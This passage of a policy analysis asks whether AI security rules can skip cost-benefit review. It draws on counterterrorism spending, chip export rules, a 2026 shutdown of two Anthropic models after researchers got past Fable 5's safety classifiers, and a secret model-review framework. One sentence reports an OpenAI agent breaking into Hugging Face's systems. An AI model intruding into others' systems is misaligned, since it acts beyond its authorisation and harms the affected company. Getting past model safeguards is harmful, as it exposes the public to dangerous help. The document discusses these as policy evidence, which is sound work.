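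The cost of fear is harder to estimate. A bombing can keep people off trains and planes for months, and Mueller and Stewart accept that psychological and political effects should count as losses. If fear made a $100 million attack ten times as costly, the spending would still have to prevent 167 attacks a year to break even. They also left out some of the costs of security, including about $10 billion a year in delays at airport screening.

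Congress approved most of this money through budgets, which OIRA doesn't review. The figures are therefore evidence of how security officials reason when nobody makes them compare costs and benefits, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a particular regulation skips OIRA.

### How Homeland Security judged risk

The Department of Homeland Security considered terrible scenarios but rarely had a method for deciding what to do about them. Mueller and Stewart, drawing on a Congressional Research Service analysis, write that it often scored potential targets out of 100. Officials added a score of up to 80, for how vulnerable a target was and how much harm its loss would do, to a score of up to 20 for how likely terrorists were to attack it.

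Under this system, a dam with 75 points for harm and none for likelihood would outrank a railway station with 50 and 20, even if nobody would ever attack the dam. In standard risk analysis, officials multiply harm by likelihood, so the dam would score zero.

This scoring isn't a form of maximin either. The department ranked targets without considering what any protective measure would achieve, so its scores couldn't show whether a measure made the worst case less bad.

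Mueller and Stewart are well-known critics of counterterrorism spending, but the National Research Council, a less partisan body within the National Academies, reached a similar view. Congress asked it to examine the department's risk analysis, and after nearly two years of work its committee reported in 2010 that, except for natural disasters, "only low confidence should be placed in most of the risk analyses". For other dangers, the committee found that the department ranked them against one another without estimating how large any of them was, trusted highly uncertain numbers and failed to document its methods. In several cases the committee couldn't tell what problem an analysis was supposed to address.

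The department could have done better without any change in the law. GAO asked it for a cost-benefit analysis of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that a study would help Congress but replied that doing one would significantly burden its resources. Mueller and Stewart estimate that a few skilled analysts could have finished the study within a year. Mueller and Stewart also searched the department's documents extensively and found only one published reference to a numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk.

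This record counts against premise 4. Homeland Security mostly chose not to do analysis when it was exempt, which also weakens a reassurance that supporters of a bypass might offer, that exempt agencies can still choose to do it. But the department was also sending its significant regulations to OIRA throughout these years, and it evidently did not learn to analyse risk well from doing so.

### Precautions that create other dangers

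In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), Jessica Stern, a terrorism scholar, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who studies risk, argued that measures against terrorism create risks of their own and that the government should review them in a structured way, much as it does environmental rules. They worried that officials who look at a single threat will miss the dangers their response adds, though they did not object to precaution itself.

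Mueller and Stewart cite a study estimating that airport screening caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because delays and added costs led some travellers to drive instead of fly. Over roughly the same period, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones. An aviation-security official has little reason to count road deaths, but an outside reviewer who also reads the transport department's rules might ask about them.

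An AI testing rule could have a similar effect if delays pushed users towards untested foreign models. The Commerce Department might not notice, because its figures would cover only models that developers submitted.

OIRA could carry out the review for side effects that Stern and Wiener recommend, but so could a body inside the security agencies, provided its members didn't work for the officials who had proposed the measure. Stern and Wiener's argument still counts heavily against using a security procedure that has no such review.

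### Security rules that analysts have assessed

Analysts have often learned something useful by trying to assess security rules. In 2008 Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of RAND published a break-even analysis of a Homeland Security rule that would require people entering by land from Canada or Mexico to carry a passport or another secure document. Using a model built for insurers, they estimated expected US terrorism losses at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. To break even, the rule would have to cut losses by 13% under the lower estimate or 7% under the higher one, which implies a cost of about $350 million a year.

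If the true risk was half what the model estimated, the required cut doubled to between 14% and 26%. Willis and LaTourrette didn't claim to know how much terrorism the rule would prevent. But an official who doubted that checking documents at land crossings would stop even one attack in ten had a specific reason to question the rule, and could explain it without classified intelligence.

Break-even figures are more useful when analysts compare several measures against the same threat. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller looked at three measures against a repeat of the September 11 hijackings: an extra barrier that protects the cockpit when its door is open, a programme that arms pilots, and air marshals.

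| Measure | Yearly cost | Breaks even if hijackers would otherwise succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cockpit barriers | $13.5 million | Once every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | Once every 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | More than twice a year |

The barriers are worthwhile under almost any estimate of the threat, while the marshals are very hard to justify. Stewart and Mueller suggest fitting barriers to every US airliner, doubling the pilots' budget and cutting the marshals' by three-quarters, which would save about $865 million a year. They considered only a direct repeat of September 11, so marshals may have some value against other crimes. Still, the government was spending most of its money on the weakest of the three measures, and people could see that without agreeing on the probability of a hijacking.

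Insurers also estimate the risk of terrorism. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. Mueller and Stewart infer that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on such a property below 1 in 30,000, and ask why Homeland Security couldn't make estimates too. The comparison is a little unfair because the government had promised to share the losses from a very large attack, which let insurers charge less than the full risk would require.

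OIRA did not insist on numbers for the benefits of Homeland Security rules. OMB left nearly all of these rules out of its yearly totals of regulatory costs and benefits because it considered judgements about a future attack "conjectural", according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test, Obama Administration Confirms*. In the first yearly report under President Obama, two of the three Homeland Security rules from the previous year had no dollar figure for their benefits.

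The center, which opposes heavy reliance on cost-benefit analysis, saw a double standard. It argued that the benefits of health and environmental rules are just as hard to forecast, so those rules should get the same treatment. It had a point about consistency. But for AI, the practice removes one of the main reasons for wanting a bypass, because Homeland Security got rules through the ordinary process without putting a dollar value on the attacks they might prevent, and the Commerce Department could ask for the same latitude.

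### The airport body scanners

Full-body scanners are the best-known case of a security measure that the government introduced before opening it to comment. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Homeland Security agency that screens air passengers, deployed them widely from 2010. Mueller and Stewart put their cost at $1.2 billion a year. GAO had said that a cost-benefit analysis of the scanners was important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone had done one.

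The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. TSA argued that it did not need to invite comments because it had only changed a screening procedure. In July 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who had run OIRA in the 1980s, wrote that few procedures affect so many people so directly. But the court rejected the group's claim that the scans were unconstitutional searches. It also let TSA keep using the machines while it wrote a rule, because removing them would have disrupted airport security.

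TSA published a proposed rule in March 2013, received more than 5,000 comments and issued the final rule in March 2016, more than four and a half years after the ruling. The public finally got an estimate of the costs, a comparison with other ways of screening passengers and a break-even analysis. By then hundreds of scanners were in use, and the final rule largely confirmed what TSA was already doing.

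The main improvement for passengers came from Congress, which in 2012 required software that shows screeners a generic outline instead of an image of the passenger's body. Many people had complained about those images from the start. A comment period before deployment would have put their complaints on the record while TSA was still choosing its equipment, though TSA might have ignored them.

Supporters of a bypass can fairly say that losing in court did TSA little harm and never interrupted the screening, but that also makes the precedent worrying. If the Commerce Department issued its testing rule without a valid exemption from public comment, a judge might leave the rule in force for years while the department invited comments. By then, developers would have built their testing programmes around the original threshold and would have less reason to argue for a better one.

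### Three technology rules from January 2025

In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued three national-security rules on commercial technology. They are unusually comparable because they came from the same White House in the same month, and two went through public comment first.

The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles bars certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software from cars that communicate with outside networks. The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data restricts transfers of large sets of Americans' sensitive data, such as health and location records, to China and five other countries. Each department sought comments on the general idea in March 2024 and on a proposed text that autumn. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, separately asked in its *Request for Comment on Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2024) what precautions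 companies should take when handling data under the Justice Department's rule.

OIRA reviewed both rules. Both departments estimated compliance costs, which for the Justice Department's data rule were roughly $500 million a year, but described the security benefits without giving them a dollar value. Analyses of most Homeland Security rules have the same gap. Even without a benefit estimate, a reader can calculate that the data rule would break even if it prevented one $5 billion loss every ten years.

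Both rules took between ten and eleven months from the first request for comments to the final text, including two rounds of comment and White House review. A rule without strong presidential backing would probably take longer, but these cases weaken the claim that ordinary rulemaking is always too slow for a security rule on a fast-moving technology.

The third rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), went much further. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and added a control on the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which someone would need to copy it. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public can comment. According to GAO, it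 took effect on January 13, two days before its publication, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it.

Hardly anyone ever had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm adds that BIS promised a replacement but had not fully settled what it would contain. The old rule stayed on the books, and because parts of it restated earlier controls, companies couldn't be sure which of those controls still applied.

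The uncertainty continued into 2026. On February 26, OIRA received a BIS rule to rescind parts of the framework (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). On May 31, BIS issued guidance to settle one of the ambiguities, confirming that exporters still needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a requirement that dated from 2023 (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS did not formally rescind the framework until November 2026, 22 months after publishing it.

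Taking public comments earlier might have prevented some of this, because BIS could have heard allied governments' and chipmakers' objections to the basic design before committing to it. BIS has sometimes listened to companies between rules. It issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* on January 16, 2025, partly because members of the public had asked for clearer procedures for checking customers. That rule also took effect before its formal comment period ended.

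### The November 2026 chip rule

The government used the interim route again for BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which finally rescinded the framework. Existing controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but the companies could still rent time on those chips in another country's data centre. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States.

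BIS filed the text for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Data centres that already serve the affected customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, so BIS has about four weeks after comments close to correct any mistakes before that deadline.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior public comment on the restrictions. That exemption doesn't cover review under Executive Order 12866, as two other export rules from 2026 show. In April, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same statute to issue another chip rule without prior comment, but said it had examined the rule under the order and found it "not significant". That spring, the Office of Information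 and Regulatory Affairs listed a BIS rule about Sudan and chemical and biological weapons as under review.

An agency can also avoid a full analysis less conspicuously by classing a rule as not significant, as BIS did with the April rule. That classification exempted the rule from the 2025 limit on regulatory costs, so BIS did not have to invoke national security. The same classification would be hard to defend for the November rule, which affects data centres around the world.

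The BIS rule does not look much like worst-case planning. BIS cites very serious dangers, including that advanced AI could be used to develop weapons of mass destruction. A planner who cared only about the worst case would presumably restrict every way a hostile state could get computing power. BIS instead reviews applications case by case, exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, and controls access only above a set level. Morrison Foerster puts that level at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined computing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

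All of these are compromises between security and commerce, and most are probably sensible. Officials weighed costs against benefits to reach them, even if they did not call it cost-benefit analysis. Under Circular A-4, BIS would normally compare the 12 million level with alternatives such as 6 million and 24 million. A data-centre operator who thinks 12 million is wrong can now tell BIS, but must comply with it in the meantime. The law firm advises companies to consider commenting on the figure and on how BIS adds together the capacity of linked sites.

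BIS describes the five countries it chose as having a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. This is a claim about probability, which security procedures supposedly do without. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-by-country account of its evidence and doesn't show how much new licences would achieve compared with better enforcement of the existing rules. BIS may have good intelligence that it can't publish, but it could still have released a summary or let cleared reviewers outside the bureau check the reasoning.

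It is also unclear who would be responsible for that reasoning. BIS (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. So more than one agency was involved, which is one of the things OIRA review is meant to ensure. But the public must send comments to BIS, which by its own account did not write the rule.

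The rule's timing also invites suspicion. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, who had stepped down days before. The government was also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for possible breaches of the chip controls. The rule doesn't mention the scandal or the investigation. But the gap it closes was real, and BIS had reason to act quickly, because a long comment period would have given Chinese companies months to sign contracts for computing power before the restrictions began.

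### Procedure, subject and politics

Of the three rules from January 2025, the two that went through public comment took effect that spring under a new president, while the one that skipped it, the diffusion framework, collapsed. Procedure may not explain the difference, because the framework also differed from the other two in almost every politically important way. It imposed limits on most of the world, including friendly countries, and threatened the sales of some of America's most valuable companies. The vehicle and data rules were aimed mainly at China and Russia, an aim both parties in Congress supported. A year of comment might have produced a better framework, or the presidential election might have ended it before it was published.

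Officials are also more likely to skip public comment when they are in a hurry, expect strong opposition or fear that companies will act before the rule begins. Any of these circumstances can make a rule fail, whether or not officials took comments. Half a dozen cases are too few to separate their effects from the effect of skipping comment, and it is too early to judge the November 2026 rule.

A few cases are enough to test sweeping claims, however. The border-document analysis shows that some security rules can be analysed, and the vehicle and data rules show that some can survive public comment. Premise 4 is only slightly stronger as a general claim, since Homeland Security scored targets without comparing worst cases and BIS traded security against commerce. Premise 5 is harder to test because it depends on the value of speed, which for a frontier AI model means how much harm could happen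 during the months of comment and review.

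## How security procedures have worked for frontier AI models in 2026

The closest thing to a direct test of premises 4 and 5 came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export-control letter to restrict two new Anthropic models. Officials acted within about a day, without White House review, public comment or a published analysis, and reversed the decision 18 days later. The White House had much more time to deliberate that summer when it wrote a secret framework for reviewing frontier models before release.

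### The June export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially dangerous help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

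Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On Friday, June 12, about 24 hours after the scramble began, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

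On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested it. The government lifted the controls that day, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

### Options short of a shutdown

Ordinary review is supposed to make an agency compare alternatives, weigh costs, show its reasoning and correct its mistakes. The department had at least four milder options on June 12.

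| Measure | Who would have lost access |
|---|---|
| Ask Anthropic to block the technique while both models stayed available | Nobody |
| Send Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until testers had checked the safeguards | Fable 5 users, for cybersecurity work only |
| Require licences only for users in countries such as Russia and China | Users in those countries |
| Suspend Fable 5 but leave Mythos 5 with its existing partners | All Fable 5 users |
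| Require a licence for every foreign person, as the department did | Everyone, because Anthropic could not check nationality |

Officials may have considered some of these alternatives and had good reasons to reject them. For example, Anthropic might have needed days to build a reliable block, and attackers could have acted in the meantime. But the department has not explained its choice, and two features of the order suggest that nobody thought hard about its scope.

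The order covered Mythos 5 even though the Amazon report was about getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and the organisations using Mythos 5 already had most of its abilities with the government's knowledge. The order also restricted access by nationality. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital could not. The American lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

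### What the order cost and what it added

The shutdown affected a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). One affected business, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Plaintiffs can be expected to use such language, but a small company that has built its product on a single model could fail if that model is unavailable for long.

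The order also interrupted safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. The Mythos 5 partners lost a tool they were using to defend software from attack. Government-approved American organisations went without it for two weeks, and when the controls ended Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, some of them abroad. A government worried about cyberattacks would ordinarily weigh weaker cyber defence against the benefits of its measure, much as an aviation regulator should count the extra road deaths when its rules lead people to drive instead of fly.

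Some of the burden remains. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

The benefit of the shutdown depends on what attackers could have done without Fable 5. Anthropic tested this after the order and found that three less capable models could also spot the vulnerabilities: GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every model the company tried could do the same. Those models stayed available throughout June. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown gave the public almost no protection against the technique in the report.

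Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Its tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had reported, and someone else might have used the same weakness to get more dangerous help. Officials could not rule that out on June 12, but they could have asked CAISI to run the same comparison before cutting off every user, or in the first days afterwards.

Even a rough calculation would have helped. Suppose the shutdown cost users $50 million a day (an invented figure), or $900 million over 18 days. If officials feared a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage, the order was worth its cost only if it cut the chance of that attack by at least nine percentage points. If they feared one that would do $1 trillion of damage, a cut of about 0.09 percentage points was enough. An economist could do this calculation in an afternoon, then ask cybersecurity experts whether this bypass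 could contribute to a trillion-dollar attack or only to the kind that weaker models already made possible.

### Who could check the evidence

Rasser quotes Anthropic as saying that the letter conveying the order "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government over the following two weeks. Rasser says it remains unclear whether any third party had validated the report's claims before Lutnick acted, or whether Anthropic had enough chance to respond.

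The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on June 16, and still could not see the evidence. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was CAISI's view of the old safeguards, the shutdown is harder to defend, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw. Outsiders can't settle this because they have only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of what the government testers found.

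The department had good reason not to publish sensitive evidence containing a working bypass for comment, but it could have had the evidence checked another way. Scientists with security clearances could have read the Amazon report within a day or two. A short public statement could also have described the severity of the problem without revealing the method.

When officials act in secret against a company they are already fighting, they can't easily show that their motive was security, even if it was. In March, before the June export order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Rasser writes that an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his own argument doesn't depend on it. Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's measures. A federal judge called them illegal and baseless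 in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), but a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Neither ruling was about the export order.

### Eighteen days to a correction

The government corrected this decision much faster than it corrects most rules. Airport scanners were in use for years before the court-ordered rulemaking ended, and BIS took about four months to abandon its framework on AI chips and much longer to remove it from the regulations. An order to one company is easier to reverse because the department can withdraw it without a new round of public comment. This case is evidence that security procedures are not always rigid.

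However, the speed depended on the officials who had made the decision. Anthropic could negotiate with them because it is a large company whose staff already worked with the agencies concerned. Legion and the British institute could only wait. The procedure did not require officials to review their decision after a set number of days, and a smaller developer with fewer contacts might have waited much longer.

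It is also unclear what the government learned. Officials withdrew the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique, but the company says making any model fully resistant to such techniques is probably impossible. Researchers will find more, and developers still had no published standard for whether a discovery would lead to a phone call or another shutdown.

### The case for acting immediately

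The government has said little in public to defend the order, so the case for it rests mainly on the circumstances. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5's abilities were uniquely attractive to attackers. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model, and its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Three days after release, a major technology company reported that it had got past them. An official who heard this on a Thursday or Friday could not know whether the weakness was narrow or general. Attackers might discover the weakness before a full assessment was finished, and taking the model offline afterward would not undo the theft of a password or damage to a power grid.

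Shutting off a hosted model is also unusually reversible. Customers lose time and money, but the company still has the model and can restore it. Option value therefore favours a short stop while officials find out how bad the problem is. The case for a stop of a few days is much stronger than the case for 18 days, because each further day does as much harm as the first while officials should be learning less.

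Supporters can also point to results. Anthropic trained the improved classifier and promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards, quick warnings about significant bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating the severity of bypasses, and set up a team to monitor the reporting channels 24 hours a day.

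The order was responsible for the classifier, which directly addressed the Amazon report, but probably for only part of the rest. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and says its promises combine that work with new proposals. An earlier executive order, issued on June 2, had already started much of the same cooperation.

Critics mostly object to the way the government acted. Anthropic called the action disproportionate, but wants strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer through a durable and transparent process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but calls its June action "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Rasser argues that letting one company's unvalidated claims decide whether another can sell its product is a form of industry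 capture, and he proposes a statutory review agency to fix this. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration's approach, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects that nobody outside the executive branch can tell whether the order was legitimate.

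### Whether using a model is an export

The department's power to send the letter is also in doubt. Export law clearly covers a company that ships a model's weights abroad, which would let a foreign buyer run the model without the company. But someone in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the model stays on its servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether that exchange is an export.

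The department relied partly on the idea of a deemed export. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over what counts as a "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item or merely having potential access to it is not necessarily a release, because neither reveals the technology itself. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the code or the design, so it is hard to justify calling the user's access a release.

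The department's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access looks more like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a conversation with a model count as a release.

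Some of Anthropic's foreign employees may work directly with the weights, and according to the essay, that kind of access probably is a release. So part of the order may have been lawful even if the part that affected customers was not.

The two provisions cited in the letter also fit the order badly. One covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to all foreigners, and the letter did not explain which of these uses the models made possible. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits better, but it still governs exports, so it also depends on whether there was an export.

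Other legal routes also have problems. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual model answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people build controlled items, but the letter named the two models, not a type of answer. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute that authorizes them protects the exchange of informational materials, which arguably include a model's answers.

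Legion put some of these arguments to a federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked a judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend it in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. That was a natural argument to make, because the act's exemption from ordinary judicial review leaves a plaintiff little room to argue that the department merely made a bad decision.

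The court apparently never decided the question. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm. Challenges to short emergency orders may often end this way, because the harm stops before a judge rules. The department could therefore send the same kind of letter to another developer while its authority to do so remains uncertain.

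### A hurried order and a careful rule

A defender of premise 4 could say that the June order was a bad example of a security procedure. Officials improvised it in about a day, under a statute that Congress wrote for other purposes, against a company they were already fighting. A careful security rule might have avoided most of the trouble. It could specify in advance how serious a bypass must be before the government acts, give officials several responses of increasing severity, send the evidence to cleared reviewers, and make any emergency order expire after a week unless renewed.

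Anthropic's draft scale shows what the first of these might involve. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. On the company's evidence, the Amazon discovery would score close to zero for added capability. A government using such a scale would need its own testers to score bypasses, because a developer will usually want a low score and a competitor may want a high one.

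The June order is therefore poor evidence of what a careful rule would achieve, and it is no evidence of whether the shutdown prevented an attack, which nobody can observe. It is better evidence on narrower questions. Some supporters of a bypass expect exempt officials to do the analysis anyway, but here they produced none that outsiders could see. The episode also shows that the government has a fast way to stop a dangerous model, at least when the developer is American and runs the model on its own or its partners' servers. That is somewhat reassuring for advocates of speed, but it weakens their case for exempting general rules, because officials could handle an emergency with an order to one company and still send the general rule through review.

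### The framework under Executive Order 14409

The model-review framework is a fairer test of deliberate security procedure, because officials had 60 days to write it and consulted the industry. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on June 2, a week before Anthropic released the two models.

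Under the order, the government develops a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as covered frontier models. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and developer choose together. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

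The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended its briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own systems, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, only some of a developer's employees can use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opens it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

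The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly disclose incidents in which an unreleased model causes harm.

These omissions count against premise 4. An official planning for the worst case would presumably worry most about models that nobody can withdraw after release. Incident reporting is about the cheapest measure that worst-case reasoning supports, yet it is missing, at least in public form. The executive order's benchmark measures cyber abilities, but not whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or shows signs that it might escape control. The framework's reference to national-security risks may be broader.

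This has practical explanations. The administration was responding to Mythos, which stood out for its hacking ability, and it has promised not to burden American developers. A voluntary American scheme was also unlikely to reach open models from Chinese companies, as Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy noted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One day after the first reports, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an extension to open models. But in each of these explanations, officials weigh danger against commercial and political drawbacks, as BIS did in its chip rule, without publishing a written comparison that others could correct.

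### How voluntary the reviews are

A company that ignores the framework breaks no known rule. The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is still a licensing system in practice, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic ten days after the president disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lutnick's action did not strictly contradict the disclaimer, because he used a different law. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under that part of the executive order, but this distinction is unlikely to reassure developers deciding whether to cooperate.

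OpenAI's behaviour supports the think tank's argument. On June 26 the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI then waited for permission to launch broadly, which the administration gave by July 8. The delay was short, and OpenAI might have agreed to it even without the order against Anthropic, since it also needs the government's goodwill for defence contracts.

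All of this happened before the framework existed. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes government records that include 28 messages to AI laboratories, sent between June 25 and September 17, identifying partners cleared for early access. Officials were evidently helping to decide who could use new models more than a month before they finished writing the framework for those decisions.

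If the system is mandatory in practice, it has the force of a rule without OIRA review or public comment. Under the framework, a developer might hold a model back for up to 30 days before even its partners can use it. Nobody has published an estimate of what that delay costs or what the reviewers find.

### The dispute over secrecy

Very few people have read the framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House presented the final text to selected companies in early August, but Axios reports that it did not let them scan or photograph the document, so even participating companies are largely relying on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling developers that they know when they are making one.

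Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing. Part of this is persuasive, because developers who knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities most alarm the government. But these reasons apply to the test, not to the procedure around it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works". Many public systems already separate the two, such as driving tests, which have public rules but don't reveal their questions in advance.

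Secrecy also favours the companies that were involved. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The Center for American Progress warns that officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but the public would have no way to notice if someone did.

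Members of Congress are in much the same position. Representative Lori Trahan called the decision not to publish disappointing, and several senators wrote to ask for information. The *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, pointed out that Congress had to decide by September 30 whether to renew legal protections that the government said its new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities needed, and would have to do so without the public knowing the terms on which companies took part.

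Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It later agreed to narrow its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found.

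The government's reasons for withholding records vary in strength. It withheld the messages about trusted partners partly because the names come from companies' confidential customer lists, which is plausible. It withheld the seven-page framework itself partly because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Outsiders can't easily judge that claim, but the government also says it cannot release even a portion of any record, which would include anything the framework says about how a company applies. The only record it identified on legal authority was a draft executive order from May 24. Voluntary reviews need little legal authority, but if these reviews are licences in practice, they need power that Congress has not given and a president's order cannot supply.

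Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal when it reviewed the documents in early November, three months after the White House finished the framework.

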